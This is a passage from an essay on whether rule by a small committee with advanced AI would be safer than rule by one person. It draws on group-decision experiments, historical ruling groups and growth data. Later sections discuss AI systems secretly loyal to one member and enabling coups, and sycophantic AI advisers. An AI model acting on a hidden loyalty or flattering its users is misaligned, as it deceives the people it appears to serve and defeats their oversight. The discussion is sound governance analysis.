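Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2015), in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, found that this accounts for most of the shift towards selfishness in their experiment. Groups of five decided how much to give back to someone who had given them something, and chose between safer and riskier lotteries. Before discussion, each member stated privately what the group should do. Chance determined whether the group's eventual decision or one of these private opinions took effect, so members had a reason to answer honestly. They then talked face to face, with no experimenter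 in the room and no set voting rule.

The middle member always had a significant influence. In the gift decisions, the members on either side of the middle did too, but the two at the extremes did not. The most cautious member had some influence over the lottery decisions, perhaps because arguments for caution are especially persuasive. In both tasks, the groups' decisions varied less than the individuals', mainly because groups restrained their extreme members.

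Each person took part in several groups, so Ambrus and colleagues could also see whether private opinions changed. Opinions tended to move towards the previous group's decision, and extreme opinions moved most, which is the reverse of polarization. The members weren't merely compromising, since other members didn't see these later opinions until the end of the experiment and couldn't tell whose they were.

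### Paying to hurt someone

None of these experiments could separate cruelty from selfishness, because a person who keeps money from a stranger may simply want the money. *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) gave people a choice that selfishness can't explain. In its first experiment, 795 Slovak university students each received €10 and could pay 50 cents to destroy €5 belonging to an anonymous counterpart. The nastiness is clearest when students destroyed the money knowing that the counterpart had chosen not to harm them.

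| How students decided | Share who chose to destroy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 4% |
| In a group of three, with one member's hidden choice picked at random | 13% |
| In a group of three, with members seeing one another's choices | 7% |
| Jointly, after a four-minute discussion | 2% |

In the hidden groups, the members never met or communicated, and none of them would learn whose choice had counted. Bauer and colleagues think this made people feel less responsible and so freer to do something nasty. Conformity is a less likely explanation, because only 7% of the students in hidden groups expected both of the others to be destructive, while 46% expected neither to be.

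Joint discussion had the opposite effect. If three people each had a 13% chance of wanting to destroy, a majority vote alone would reduce the rate to about 5%. But persuasion seems to have mattered too. Of the few groups where most members had first chosen to destroy, 89% decided against it after talking. Of the groups where most members had first chosen not to, only 2% switched to destruction.

The discussion always came last, so some of the fall may reflect practice or changed expectations. Bauer and colleagues' two large surveys of Slovak adults compared people deciding alone with people in hidden groups, without any joint discussion. In the first, of 4,243 people, destruction rose from 13% among those deciding alone to 21% in groups, although the survey company hadn't assigned people to the two conditions purely at random. In the second, people could also pay to help a passive counterpart.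 Among the 1,689 who had to pay for their choice, destruction rose from 3.3% to 5.2%, a barely statistically significant increase.

The earlier calculations for a committee of seven assumed that each member had a 2% chance of being cruel whatever the circumstances. If hiding among colleagues tripled that to 6%, roughly as it did for the students, the chance of at least one member acting cruelly would rise from 13% to 35%. The chance of a cruel majority would rise from 1 in 190,000 to about 1 in 2,600. A secret ballot might therefore protect a member who is afraid to speak up for mercy while making it easier for others to vote for cruelty.

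Discussion seems to have made the students better at pursuing their own profit rather than generally kinder, so they did less pointless harm but exploited others more. In another game, each could take €4 from a counterpart to gain €2. When the counterpart had chosen not to take anything, students took the money in 46% of the hidden choices, but 55% of groups took it after discussion. A committee like this might reject a prison for its enemies but still approve the suffering digital workers because they are useful.

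### Professional investors

Bär and colleagues studied several thousand American share funds, some run by one manager and others by a team. The teams' investment styles stayed closer to the average for similar funds, they concentrated less on particular industries, and they were less likely to have extremely good or bad results. We would expect the opposite if discussion pushed professionals to extremes. The differences were larger for teams with more members. Bär and colleagues also cite a study by Adams and Ferreira in which groups betting on when ice would break up made less extreme choices than individuals.

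Sah and Stiglitz's work on organisations would predict that teams make more moderate choices, since compromise partly cancels out their members' quirks. If one manager loves bank shares and another loves car shares, they will probably buy some of each. Bär, Ciccotello and Ruenzi (2010), in *Risk management and team-managed mutual funds*, found that team-managed funds had more reliable investment styles and more stable performance.

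But fund companies choose which funds get teams, and they may choose funds that were meant to be cautious anyway. Bär and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of funds and managers, and offer some evidence that this choice doesn't explain their results. The data are also a problem. In *To Group or Not to Group?*, Patel and Sarkissian (2017) checked two widely used databases, including the one Bär and colleagues used, against official records and found large errors in who managed each fund. These errors had made studies underestimate the effect of teams on annual returns by up to half a percentage point. With more accurate data, teams had better average returns than single managers, whereas Bär and colleagues had found slightly worse ones.

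That correction concerns the average, not the spread. Random errors would have made teams and single managers look more alike than they were, so the true difference in spread would be larger. Errors that were more common among unusual funds could have biased the result either way.

### What might explain the difference

Which way members lean at the start explains some of the conflict between studies. Ambrus and colleagues suggest that groups look cautious when the middle member is more cautious than the average, and bold when the middle member is bolder. Two studies could therefore find opposite shifts even if the groups in both simply followed their middle member.

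The decision rule also affects which members have influence. In a bargaining model by Compte and Jehiel, which Ambrus and colleagues discuss, the group votes on a series of proposals until one passes. Under majority rule, only the middle member can influence the expected result. Under unanimity, the two most extreme members do, because nothing passes until both accept it. The Innsbruck teams had to be unanimous, which may be why their most selfish members did so well. Unanimity also let the generous member in the longest chat get €1 for the recipients when the other two wanted to give them nothing.

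A rival group could make discussion more dangerous. According to one theory of polarization, people prove their loyalty by taking positions that set their group apart from outsiders. Earlier research, including a 2003 meta-analysis by Wildschut and colleagues, found that groups cooperate less with other groups than individuals do with each other. But the nastiness that Bauer and colleagues found didn't require rivalry. The hidden groups, whose members had nothing in common, were nastier than the groups whose members sat together.

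It is less clear how much diversity helps. If groups polarize because they hear mostly one side's arguments, a committee with members on both sides should polarize less. Bär and colleagues found no clear relationship between a fund management team's diversity and how extreme its decisions were. But fund managers of different ages and backgrounds may still agree on the fund's purpose, so the finding may not apply to a ruling committee, whose members might disagree about what they want the future to be.

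### From students to rulers

The members of the laboratory groups were strangers who talked for a few minutes about a few euros. A ruling committee might argue for decades over irreversible decisions, and its members would be people who had sought or seized power. The experiments are more useful for showing which features of a group matter than for estimating how often rulers would be cruel. Even among Slovak adults deciding alone, the rate of destruction fell from 13% in one survey to 3.3% in the next, after the researchers changed the task.

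The experiments could be too reassuring because destruction cost the students money, so anyone who opposed it could point out that the group would be poorer. A committee with a superintelligence could torture its enemies while giving up almost nothing, and opponents would lose that argument. Bauer and colleagues also ran a version of the last survey in which destruction was free, and 5.1% of people deciding alone chose it, compared with 3.3% when they had to pay. The hidden group made no statistically significant difference in the free version.

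Fund managers are closer to a ruling committee in some ways, because they are professionals with a lot to lose. But a fund manager who makes a terrible investment soon sees the losses and may be fired. Nobody could fire the committee, and the suffering it caused wouldn't show up as losses of its own.

### Colleagues who can disagree

Having several power-holders might help them reflect, as well as allowing them to outvote the worst among them. Forethought argues that a lone dictator may have only yes-men who depend on him completely, while people with power of their own can challenge one another's values. It expects most of this benefit to come from going from one power-holder to between ten and a hundred. The benefit may be small if they all share an ideology.

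A colleague might also defend a moral idea the others had never considered. People without power could do this too, but they may be too dependent on the rulers to keep arguing for it, or the rulers may not take them seriously. One member might also ask the AI to make the best case for every known moral view and to invent new ones. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this. At the higher rate, a committee of seven has a 52% chance of including such a person, compared with a 10% chance that a single ruler would be one. At the lower rate, the committee's chance is about 0.07%.

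These numbers are guesses, and the experiments only partly support the argument. Ambrus and colleagues found that people change their private opinions after a discussion, and Bauer and colleagues found that most of the destructive majorities backed down. But the Innsbruck student who had given away half of his or her money before the discussion gave nothing after listening to colleagues. Discussion can pull unusually kind people towards the middle as well as unusually cruel ones. Moving to the middle is good if most members are decent, but not if they all share a moral blind spot.

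Colleagues may not be honest either. A committee member who wants the galaxies for her own project has a reason to tell a rival that his plans are foolish, so he has a reason to dismiss what she says even when she is right. He might find it easier to believe an adviser with nothing to gain.

### What AI advisers would change

An AI could be that adviser. In the example of the former general, the three members knew six arguments for harshness and one for mercy. If there were five more good arguments for mercy, an honest AI could supply them, and discussion would no longer favour harshness just because of which arguments the members knew. The AI might do less to counter members' wish for approval, since a member who fears looking soft can find an argument convincing and still keep quiet.

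The committee could deal with that fear by having the AI collect each member's opinion privately before the discussion and report the results without names. A member who thought everyone else wanted revenge might learn that four of them didn't. The final vote could still be public, so nobody could support cruelty without the others knowing. This would combine the private opinions in Ambrus and colleagues' experiment with the open joint decision that produced the least destruction among the Slovak students.

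Flattering AIs would have the opposite effect, especially if each member had one. Members would hear better and better arguments for what they already wanted, and come to the meeting more confident and less open to persuasion. Forethought points out that the benefits of disagreement depend on power-holders spending time with one another, rather than retreating to friends without power and sycophantic AIs. Seven members who each retreated this way could still outvote a sadist, but they would be unlikely to change his mind or one another's.

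## Committees whose members think alike or obey one member

A majority vote protects people from one cruel committee member only if most of his colleagues disagree with him and can safely say so. They may share his views if they all rose through the same movement, and objecting may be unsafe if he can have them arrested. Several twentieth-century ruling groups failed in one or both of these ways, though a few ended a terror or forced a failed leader to retire.

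### Seven members from one movement

Each member of the earlier committee of seven had an independent 2% chance of having a cruel preference that outweighs everything else. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that all seven come from a movement in which 60% of people have such a preference. Each member's overall chance stays at 2% if the chance for members from anywhere else is about 1.4%.

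If the movement fills the committee, there is a 71% chance that at least four of the seven members are cruel. The movement has a 1% chance of filling it, so the overall chance of a cruel majority from this route is about 0.7%. The chance that an ordinary committee has a cruel majority by coincidence adds almost nothing. A single ruler from the same pool has a 2% chance of being cruel, so the committee reduces the risk about threefold, compared with several-thousandfold when members were independent.

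Requiring more votes also helps much less than it did before.

| Votes a cruel plan needs | Chance it passes with independent members | Chance it passes if the movement may fill the committee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 140 |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 240 |
| 6 of 7 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 1 in 630 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 780 billion | 1 in 3,600 |

The value correlation in this example is only about 0.17. The chance that the committee includes any cruel member falls from 13% to about 10%, because cruel members are more likely to appear together and so are spread over fewer committees. Someone who looked at a hundred such committees would probably see nothing wrong with most of them.

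If the movement had a 2.8% chance of filling the committee, the committee would be no safer than a single ruler. At 3.3%, all the cruel people in the pool would come from the movement, and the committee's risk would be 2.4%, slightly worse than the ruler's 2%. A lone ruler from the movement has a 40% chance of not being cruel, but on a committee filled by the movement, the cruel majority would usually outvote the members who aren't cruel.

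It also matters how common cruelty is within the movement. If 40% of its people were cruel instead of 60%, a committee drawn from it would have a cruel majority only 29% of the time. But Althaus and Baumann cite research linking sadism, psychopathy and similar traits to support for political violence, so a movement that promises to crush its enemies may contain far more sadists than the general population.

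### What makes a movement fanatical

A movement can be dangerous even if most of its members aren't sadists. Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, define fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. They consider it most dangerous when all three are present. Somebody who held Nazi beliefs tentatively could still change his mind, and somebody who hated his enemies but ruled out violence would do much less harm.

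They list the ten deadliest episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800 and judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight. The eight include the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and the Taiping Rebellion, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought a holy war in nineteenth-century China. The exceptions are the First World War and Leopold's Congo, where they think greed was the main cause. The atrocities they found that each killed more than 100,000 people caused 266 million deaths in total, and these ten account for 181 million of them.

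The essay acknowledges that its count depends on several judgement calls and that it wasn't written by historians. The count splits the Second World War into three entries and leaves out famines that nobody intended, such as those in British India and the one that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. A more basic difficulty for our question is that Hitler, Stalin and Mao each dominated their colleagues as well as sharing an ideology with them, so we can't use the count to judge how dangerous a fanatical committee would be without a dictator.

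Readers raised other objections, mostly in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay. One reader wrote privately that it is circular to count only intentional killings and then find that fanatics did most of them. A co-author replied in the comments that people also kill intentionally for resources or strategic advantage, and that the list includes two such cases. The reply answers that objection, but leaving out accidental deaths still makes indifference look less dangerous than it is. Another reader argued that the aesthetic wish to preserve nature, including all the suffering of wild animals, might matter more in the long run than the wish to kill an enemy. The same co-author answered that nature lovers don't want the suffering itself and might accept a deal to remove it.

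A sociologist from Indonesia pointed to the killing of 500,000 to a million people there in 1965–66, which Western governments encouraged while describing themselves as defenders of freedom. The author agreed that this was an atrocity, but blamed fanatical anti-communism rather than liberal principles. Others thought this too convenient, since communists also say that Stalin betrayed their principles. The author's best answer was that liberal democracies have courts, elections and a free press, which can expose and correct such crimes. If so, these institutions may protect people more than liberal beliefs do. One commenter drew this conclusion, asked who would decide which ideologies count as fanatical, and preferred to make rulers accountable to the people they affect. Another worried, as did the author, that anyone who believes the far future is almost infinitely valuable could use that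 belief to justify anything.

Conquerors can also kill on a huge scale without an ideology of hatred, as the Mongols arguably did. Fanaticism matters especially for a committee because it can give all the members the same reason to be cruel.

### Punishment as a common goal

Most people think serious wrongdoers deserve some suffering, but they would punish few people and eventually stop. Althaus and colleagues argue that fanaticism can remove both limits, because fanatics may think everyone who disagrees with them is wicked and no punishment is too long. Past regimes had to pay for prisons and guards, but advanced AI could make endless punishment cheap.

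For the essay's survey, researchers asked people in six countries whether humans ought to build a hell, if there isn't one already, where all evil people would suffer terribly without end. Of 3,082 respondents, 1,084 passed the checks for attention, honesty and consistency. The researchers then counted people who agreed, separately chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for the most evil people, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14% met all three conditions, compared with 19 to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

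These figures probably reflect how people answer strange questions more than what they would do. Respondents came from online panels, may have hurried to earn more, and often contradicted themselves. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample passed the checks. Some people may have used the question simply to say how much they dislike evil. However, the paper notes that telling a powerful AI what to do might be about as easy as answering a survey.

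If we took the answers literally, a random committee wouldn't offer much protection in the countries with the higher figures. The chance that a majority of seven independent members wants an eternal hell is 0.5% if each member has a 12% chance of wanting one, and 4.6% if each has a 22% chance.

Bargaining may fail with fanatics too. A sadist might agree to spare his victims in return for a larger share of the galaxies, but a fanatic may see any such offer as a request to betray what he holds sacred. The essay suggests that malevolent people are probably easier to bargain with than fanatics, because they tend to be selfish. Longer reflection might not help either. A believer who thinks he already has the final truth may wish he were more devout, and an AI that made him more like the person he wants to be would then make him worse.

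A fanatical committee may look more united than it is. Some people in fanatical movements are true believers, while others are opportunists or are afraid to disagree. If members compete to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments, someone who proposes nothing worse than execution for the enemy may come under suspicion. The committee could then vote for something that most members privately oppose.

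### The Ottoman leadership in 1915

The Committee of Union and Progress, a nationalist party that seized control of the Ottoman government in 1913, organised the deportation and massacre of the empire's Armenians during the First World War. Estimates of the death toll usually range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million. Talaat Pasha, the interior minister, directed the deportations. Enver Pasha ran the war ministry, and Bahaeddin Şakir and Mehmed Nâzım, two physicians on the party's central committee, were among the strongest supporters of the killing.

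Historians disagree about how much control one man had. In *Talaat Pasha* (2018), Hans-Lukas Kieser presents Talaat as the leading figure of a single-party dictatorship. In *"They Can Live in the Desert but Nowhere Else"* (2015), Ronald Suny puts more weight on fears and resentments that the leaders shared. He argues that they had no long-standing plan for genocide, but that military defeat and the threat from Russia convinced them that the Armenians endangered the empire's survival.

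Even if Talaat led, he didn't rule his colleagues by terror as Stalin did. Cavid Bey, a prominent party member, had resigned as finance minister over the decision to enter the war. He condemned the massacres in his diary, survived, and returned to the government in 1917. He and other leaders could probably have objected more forcefully without being killed, but too few of them wanted to stop the massacres.

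Some of the strongest resistance came from lower-ranking officials. Celal Bey, governor of Aleppo and then of Konya, obstructed the deportations until the government dismissed him. Hüseyin Nesimi, a district governor who also refused to cooperate, was murdered. Their resistance saved some lives for a time. The leaders' shared belief was enough to produce a genocide, although Talaat's energy and control of the interior ministry made it much easier to carry out.

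### The Khmer Rouge leadership

In Cambodia, shared beliefs and the dominance of one man reinforced each other. Pol Pot led the Communist Party of Kampuchea, whose inner circle of fewer than ten people took control of the country in April 1975. He, Ieng Sary and Son Sen had all become communists as students in Paris, and he and Ieng Sary had married sisters. The new rulers emptied the cities within days and soon abolished money and private property. In less than four years, between 1.5 and 2 million people, about a fifth to a quarter of the population, were executed or died of hunger, overwork or disease.

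The leaders broadly agreed on the revolution, and the few known dissenters had little power. Hou Yuon, a veteran communist who reportedly opposed emptying the towns, disappeared in 1975. Regional commanders with their own troops were best able to stop Pol Pot, but he and his allies purged them one region at a time. So Phim, who ran the east and belonged to the inner circle, killed himself in 1978 as forces loyal to the centre closed in. Later that year Vorn Vet, another member of the inner circle, was sent to the Tuol Sleng prison, where the regime tortured and killed thousands of its own followers.

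Michael Vickery's *Cambodia, 1975–1982* (1984) emphasised the anger of poor peasants and the large differences between regions. Ben Kiernan's *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996) put more weight on the leadership's drive to control everything from the centre. If Kiernan is right, the leaders' shared beliefs explain why they began, and Pol Pot's growing power helps explain why nobody could make them stop until the Vietnamese army overthrew them in January 1979.

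### Stalin's Politburo in 1937–38

The Soviet Union also had collective leadership on paper, with the Politburo as the Communist Party's highest committee. In July 1937 the Politburo approved an order from the secret police that gave each region arrest quotas. Nationally, the quotas called for about 76,000 people to be shot and 193,000 to be sent to camps. Regional officials asked for higher quotas and received them. By the end of 1938 the police had shot about 680,000 people.

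In *Master of the House* (2009), Oleg Khlevniuk uses the Politburo's papers to argue that Stalin planned and directed the terror. Other members signed lists of people to be shot, but none had started the campaign or could have ended it. In *The Road to Terror* (1999), J. Arch Getty and Oleg Naumov give a larger role to the wider party elite, who feared conspiracies and often supported repression until it reached them. The two accounts are partly compatible. Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's closest colleague, still defended the terror in old age, when he had nothing left to fear from Stalin.

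Stalin's colleagues might have been able to restrain him a decade earlier, but by 1937 he controlled the secret police and formal Politburo meetings had become rare. He had at least five full or candidate members of the Politburo shot. Khrushchev said in a 1956 speech that 98 of the 139 people elected to the party's larger Central Committee in 1934 had been arrested and shot. In 1948 Molotov abstained when the Politburo voted to expel his own wife from the party. He soon wrote to apologise for abstaining, but the police arrested her anyway.

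Such a committee casts seven votes that reflect only one independent opinion. The members' private values might be only weakly correlated, but the variance formula would mislead us because the outcome isn't an average of those values.

### Mao at Lushan in 1959

The Chinese leaders who met at Lushan in July 1959 had a good chance to prevent a catastrophe. Mao's Great Leap Forward had forced peasants into huge communes, and local officials were reporting impossibly large harvests. Mao had already admitted some mistakes, and the meeting was supposed to correct more of them.

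Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, set out his criticisms in a private letter to Mao. Mao had copies distributed to everyone present and then attacked Peng as an enemy of the party. Mao said he would go to the countryside and raise another army if the existing one sided with Peng. Members who shared Peng's doubts had to choose between the two men rather than between two farm policies. They condemned Peng. He lost his post, and the party launched a campaign against anyone who thought like him.

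The second volume of Roderick MacFarquhar's *The Origins of the Cultural Revolution* (1983) treats the meeting as a turning point, after which the leadership revived the policies it had been about to moderate. Althaus and colleagues put the famine's death toll at around 30 million, though estimates vary widely. Mao didn't want people to starve. His colleagues knew enough to stop the Leap much sooner, and most of them would have preferred to, but they couldn't disagree with Mao and keep their positions.

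Other leaders eventually retreated from the Leap, mainly between 1960 and 1962. Mao took revenge in the Cultural Revolution, during which both Peng and Liu Shaoqi, the head of state who had helped lead the retreat, died after years of mistreatment.

### What happened after the dictators died

Stalin died in March 1953, and nearly all the men who took over had helped him kill people. Within weeks they announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, and dropped an invented case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors. Later that year they abolished the special boards that had sentenced people without trial. In 1956 Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes at a party congress.

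This comes close to a controlled comparison, because the ideology and many of the committee's members stayed the same after Stalin died. It suggests that his power mattered more to the scale of the terror than any belief he shared with his colleagues. His colleagues also had a selfish reason to end the terror, since each could have been the next victim. They protected outsiders much less reliably. In 1956 the same leadership sent tanks to crush an uprising in Hungary, killing about 2,500 people.

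They also didn't trust one another at first. In June 1953 the others had army officers arrest Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the secret police and had sponsored many of the early reforms, and he was shot in December. In 1957 a majority of the party's top committee, by then called the Presidium, tried to remove Khrushchev. He appealed to the larger Central Committee, the army helped fly that committee's members to Moscow, and he won. This time the losers lived, and Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia while Georgy Malenkov went to manage a power station.

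In October 1964 the Presidium removed Khrushchev, its strongest member, without bloodshed. It called him back from holiday, criticised his erratic decisions and retired him on a pension. Khrushchev had no force he could use against the plotters because the head of the secret police supported them. None of Stalin's colleagues could have attempted such a removal in 1937. Khrushchev's successors also decided that one person should no longer lead both the party and the government.

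China followed a similar course after Mao died in September 1976. Within a month his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, had Mao's widow and three other radical leaders arrested. Deng Xiaoping gradually displaced Hua, who kept his freedom and stayed on the Central Committee for another two decades. The leadership ended the Cultural Revolution's persecutions, rehabilitated many of their victims, and in 1982 limited the head of state to two consecutive terms.

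It is unclear how much credit the committees deserve for this. Joseph Torigian argues in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) that personal prestige, damaging information and control of soldiers and police decided these succession struggles more than votes did. Khrushchev's survival in 1957 fits this argument well, since he had lost the Presidium vote. Deng also kept the final say on important questions without holding the top party post. In 1989 he and other party elders imposed martial law on Beijing against the wishes of Zhao Ziyang, the party leader. Troops then killed hundreds of protesters, possibly many more. In 2018 China's legislature removed the limit on presidential terms.

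Althaus and Baumann offer a different reason for hope, which is that relatively benevolent people, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, sometimes rise to the top of autocratic systems. A strong leader can therefore also be more benevolent than his colleagues, and a committee with tight control over Gorbachev might have blocked most of his reforms.

### How a committee becomes personal rule

Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) explains how a leader who starts out sharing power can end up like Stalin. At first the leader depends on allies who each control something he needs, such as soldiers or officials. He would like to take some of their power, and no court will stop him. Their main protection is a credible threat to remove him. Rulers have good reason to take that threat seriously, because insiders overthrew about two-thirds of 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power unconstitutionally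 since the Second World War.

But a coup is dangerous, and the allies often can't tell what the leader is doing. A new police chief might be a sensible appointment or the start of a takeover. Allies who rebel too readily risk their lives over nothing, but the leader becomes harder to remove if they wait. A leader who gets away with enough small grabs eventually becomes so powerful that no ally would dare to challenge him. Svolik calls this an "established" autocracy, as opposed to a "contested" one, in which the allies can still threaten the leader.

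Suppose a coup against the chair of our committee would have an 80% chance of success, and the other members will attempt one only if the chance is above 50%. Each time the chair secretly replaces a commander, the chance falls by 10 percentage points, so after three replacements he is safe. If the other members have a 30% chance of noticing each replacement in time to act, he succeeds in making all three about 34% of the time, compared with less than 3% if they have a 70% chance of noticing.

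Svolik thinks that institutions such as regular meetings and fixed terms can preserve shared power because they make it easier to see when a leader breaks the rules. They don't protect shared power if the leader's allies can no longer punish him. Stalin, for example, could stop holding meetings.

The struggle may also favour the worst member. Suppose each of our seven members has an independent 2% chance of being cruel, and a cruel member is five times as likely as any other to become dominant. If someone becomes dominant, there is about a 6% chance that he is cruel. A committee with an even chance of collapsing into personal rule would therefore have about a 3% chance of ending up under a cruel ruler, compared with 2% if the ruler were chosen at random from the same pool.

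### AI that serves one member

If a committee's shared AI secretly obeys only the chair, while his colleagues think it serves them all equally, he wouldn't need to quietly replace three members. Davidson and colleagues call this a secret loyalty in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Once AI systems replaced the soldiers and police, the chance of a successful coup against him could fall to almost nothing. Khrushchev fell because the head of his secret police was willing to act against him, and Beria fell because army officers agreed to arrest him. An AI with a secret loyalty to either man would have warned and protected him.

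The other members might not discover this until they tried to overrule him. Until then, the committee could meet, vote and appear to work normally, because the chair would have no reason to reveal his control while he was winning. Althaus and colleagues repeat Davidson and colleagues' recommendation that independent auditors search AI systems for secret loyalties. A committee would need such an audit before it gave the AI control of its weapons, because nobody could act on the result afterwards.

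### AI that serves the committee as a body

The members could instead build an AI that acts only on a valid vote and shows every order to everyone. This would address both problems in Svolik's account, because no member could gather power secretly and the AI could remove a chair who tried. With such an AI in place, Mao couldn't have threatened at Lushan to raise another army.

The committee would still have to decide who belongs to it. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, study purges by asking what the survivors would do to one another next. They allow for unequal power, but the idea is easiest to see when each member has one vote. Suppose the AI obeys any majority of the current members, even one that votes to expel a colleague, and each member cares above all about keeping a seat.

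Two members cannot expel each other, because neither has a majority alone. If there are three, two of them can expel the third. If there are four, an expulsion needs three votes, but one of the remaining three would soon be expelled too, so cautious members refuse and the group is stable. In a committee of seven, any four members can therefore expel the other three and then feel secure. If one of the four later dies, two of the remaining three can expel the third.

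Real politicians may not look so far ahead. In the 1920s Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Stalin defeat Leon Trotsky, and Nikolai Bukharin then helped Stalin defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev. Stalin later had all four killed. An AI that carried out each majority decision wouldn't have prevented this. It could have done so if its instructions had protected every member's seat, or if people outside the committee had been required to approve any expulsion and choose the replacement.

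An AI's loyalty to the whole committee doesn't protect against beliefs that all the members share, and may make things worse. The Ottoman leaders depended on provincial governors, some of whom refused to deport anyone. An AI loyal to the committee would have carried out the orders everywhere. An AI loyal to the Khmer Rouge's leaders might have kept them in power by defeating the Vietnamese army. With such an AI, even a committee that no member dominates could impose its beliefs permanently.

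Althaus and colleagues suggest that any lasting constitution for a world with such AI should forbid anyone to inflict extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. An AI trained to put that rule above its controllers' votes could refuse even a unanimous order to inflict such suffering. The rule would have to be in place before a fanatical movement filled the committee, and the AI would also have to refuse to let the new members repeal it.

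## What countries and firms show about concentrated power

To learn how much rulers usually differ from one another, we need records of every leader, not just those famous for doing great harm, such as Stalin, Mao and the Ottoman leaders of 1915. Economists have assembled such records for most countries. They usually judge leaders by economic growth, the yearly change in a country's income per person, because estimates of it exist for many countries over long periods.

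### Growth under autocracies and democracies

In *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, Almeida and Ferreira tested Sah's conjecture that more centralized societies perform less predictably. They compared growth across countries and over time within each country, and found more variation under autocracy in both cases. Some measures of government policy also varied more under autocracy. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to be among the best performers, and also among the worst.

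Economic growth has varied more among autocracies than among democracies for most of the past two centuries. Between 1800 and 2009, income per person grew by an average of 1.5% a year in autocracies and 2.6% in democracies. If we take each country's growth in each decade as one observation, the standard deviation was about 3.1 percentage points for autocracies and 2.4 for democracies. The years from 1900 to 1939 were an exception, because the First World War and the Great Depression hit several democracies hard. The difference in variation was especially large between 1990 and 2009. Incomes fell over the decade in 28% of the autocratic cases and 7% of the democratic ones, and grew by more than 10% a year in 5.5% and 0.6% respectively. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, which uses data from more than 180 states since 1789, also reports more variation among autocracies,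 over both short and long periods.

Long-term growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. Autocracies tend to be poorer, and poor economies are volatile under any government, but the difference remains when we leave rich countries out. Growth is especially unpredictable in closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the legislature or the chief executive. As a country becomes more democratic, its growth also tends to become steadier, although this effect is only about a third as large as the difference between countries.

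In *Benevolent Autocrats*, Easterly (2011) warns against judging autocracy by its famous successes. Of the ten developing countries he counts whose incomes grew by more than 4% a year between 1960 and 2008, nine were autocracies. But these were only nine of 89 autocracies, and another ten autocracies were the worst performers in the group. None of the 13 democracies did that badly. If democracies were as likely as autocracies to do that badly, though, there would still be about a 21% chance that none of the 13 did, so this is only weak evidence for democracy.

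Successful autocrats may also deserve less credit than they get. Many took over economies that were already growing quickly and kept growing, whereas the damage bad autocrats do is easier to detect. If so, one-person rule has widened the range of growth rates mostly at the low end.

A small ruling committee might not bring much of the steadier economic growth seen in democracies. Growth is about equally volatile in countries anywhere in the lower half of a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy, and is much steadier only in countries above that. The index measures elections and political freedoms rather than the number of people in charge, so we can't use it to see what happens when power passes from one person to seven. But an unelected committee would score close to zero, just as a dictator would.

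### Good and bad years under the same ruler

Easterly accepts that growth varies more under autocracy, but doubts that differences between rulers are the main reason, because growth often changes dramatically under the same ruler. If rulers were the main reason, a country should grow quickly for most of a good autocrat's time in power and slowly for most of a bad one's.

Two hypothetical autocrats each rule a different country for four years. Under one, annual economic growth is 9%, −3%, 8% and −2%, an average of 3%. Under the other, it is −4%, 8%, −3% and 7%, an average of 2%. Growth swings widely from year to year in both countries, but the averages are only one percentage point apart.

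Real autocracies look somewhat like this. In data on 107 countries from 1952 to 1999, Easterly found that growth varied more within an autocrat's term (a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points) than between autocrats' averages (3.3 points). Differences between leaders accounted for 29% of the variance in growth under autocracy and 55% under democracy, the reverse of what we would expect if autocrats mattered more than democratic leaders.

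Even the figure of 3.3 partly reflects luck, because a leader who rules for only a few years may happen to have good or bad ones. To measure this effect, Easterly simulated growth for imaginary leaders who had no influence on it. Their averages still had a standard deviation of 2.9. Since variances add, subtracting the square of 2.9 from the square of 3.3 and taking the square root leaves about 1.5 percentage points for real differences between autocrats. The table applies this correction to all four of the datasets he used.

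| Countries and period | Spread between autocrats | After removing luck | Spread between democratic leaders | After removing luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 countries, 1858–2004 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 107 countries, 1952–1999 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 50 countries, 1960–2004 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 75 countries, 1962–1999 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Autocrats differ from one another more than democratic leaders do in three of the four datasets. Easterly emphasises leaders' share of the variance, which can hide this difference because any leader's share looks small in a volatile economy. But he is right that rulers usually explain little of the extra volatility. In the data on 107 countries, the larger differences between autocrats account for only about 4% of the extra variance in yearly growth under autocracy. In the data on 75 countries they account for about half, the only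 result that clearly contradicts him. He suggests this result may come partly from cutting some leaders' terms short to give every country the same number of years.

These figures may also be too high, because growth can affect who rules. Leaders tend to lose power after a run of bad years and keep it after good ones. Easterly therefore treats his estimates of leaders' influence as upper limits.

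Lasting differences between countries account for only about a tenth of the variance in growth among autocracies, so little of it seems to come from some autocratic systems being good for growth and others bad, whoever leads them. Easterly thinks the evidence fits better with the idea that democracies cope better with shocks from outside politics, such as a sudden fall in the price of a country's main export.

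He isn't sure of that either. Compared with democracies, autocracies tend to have more civil wars, rely more on exporting commodities and keep less reliable statistics. When he adjusts for these and six other characteristics, the effect of democracy on volatility is no longer statistically significant. It is significant if he adjusts only for civil war, population and commodity exports. Many of the characteristics tend to occur together, so the data can't separate their effects very well.

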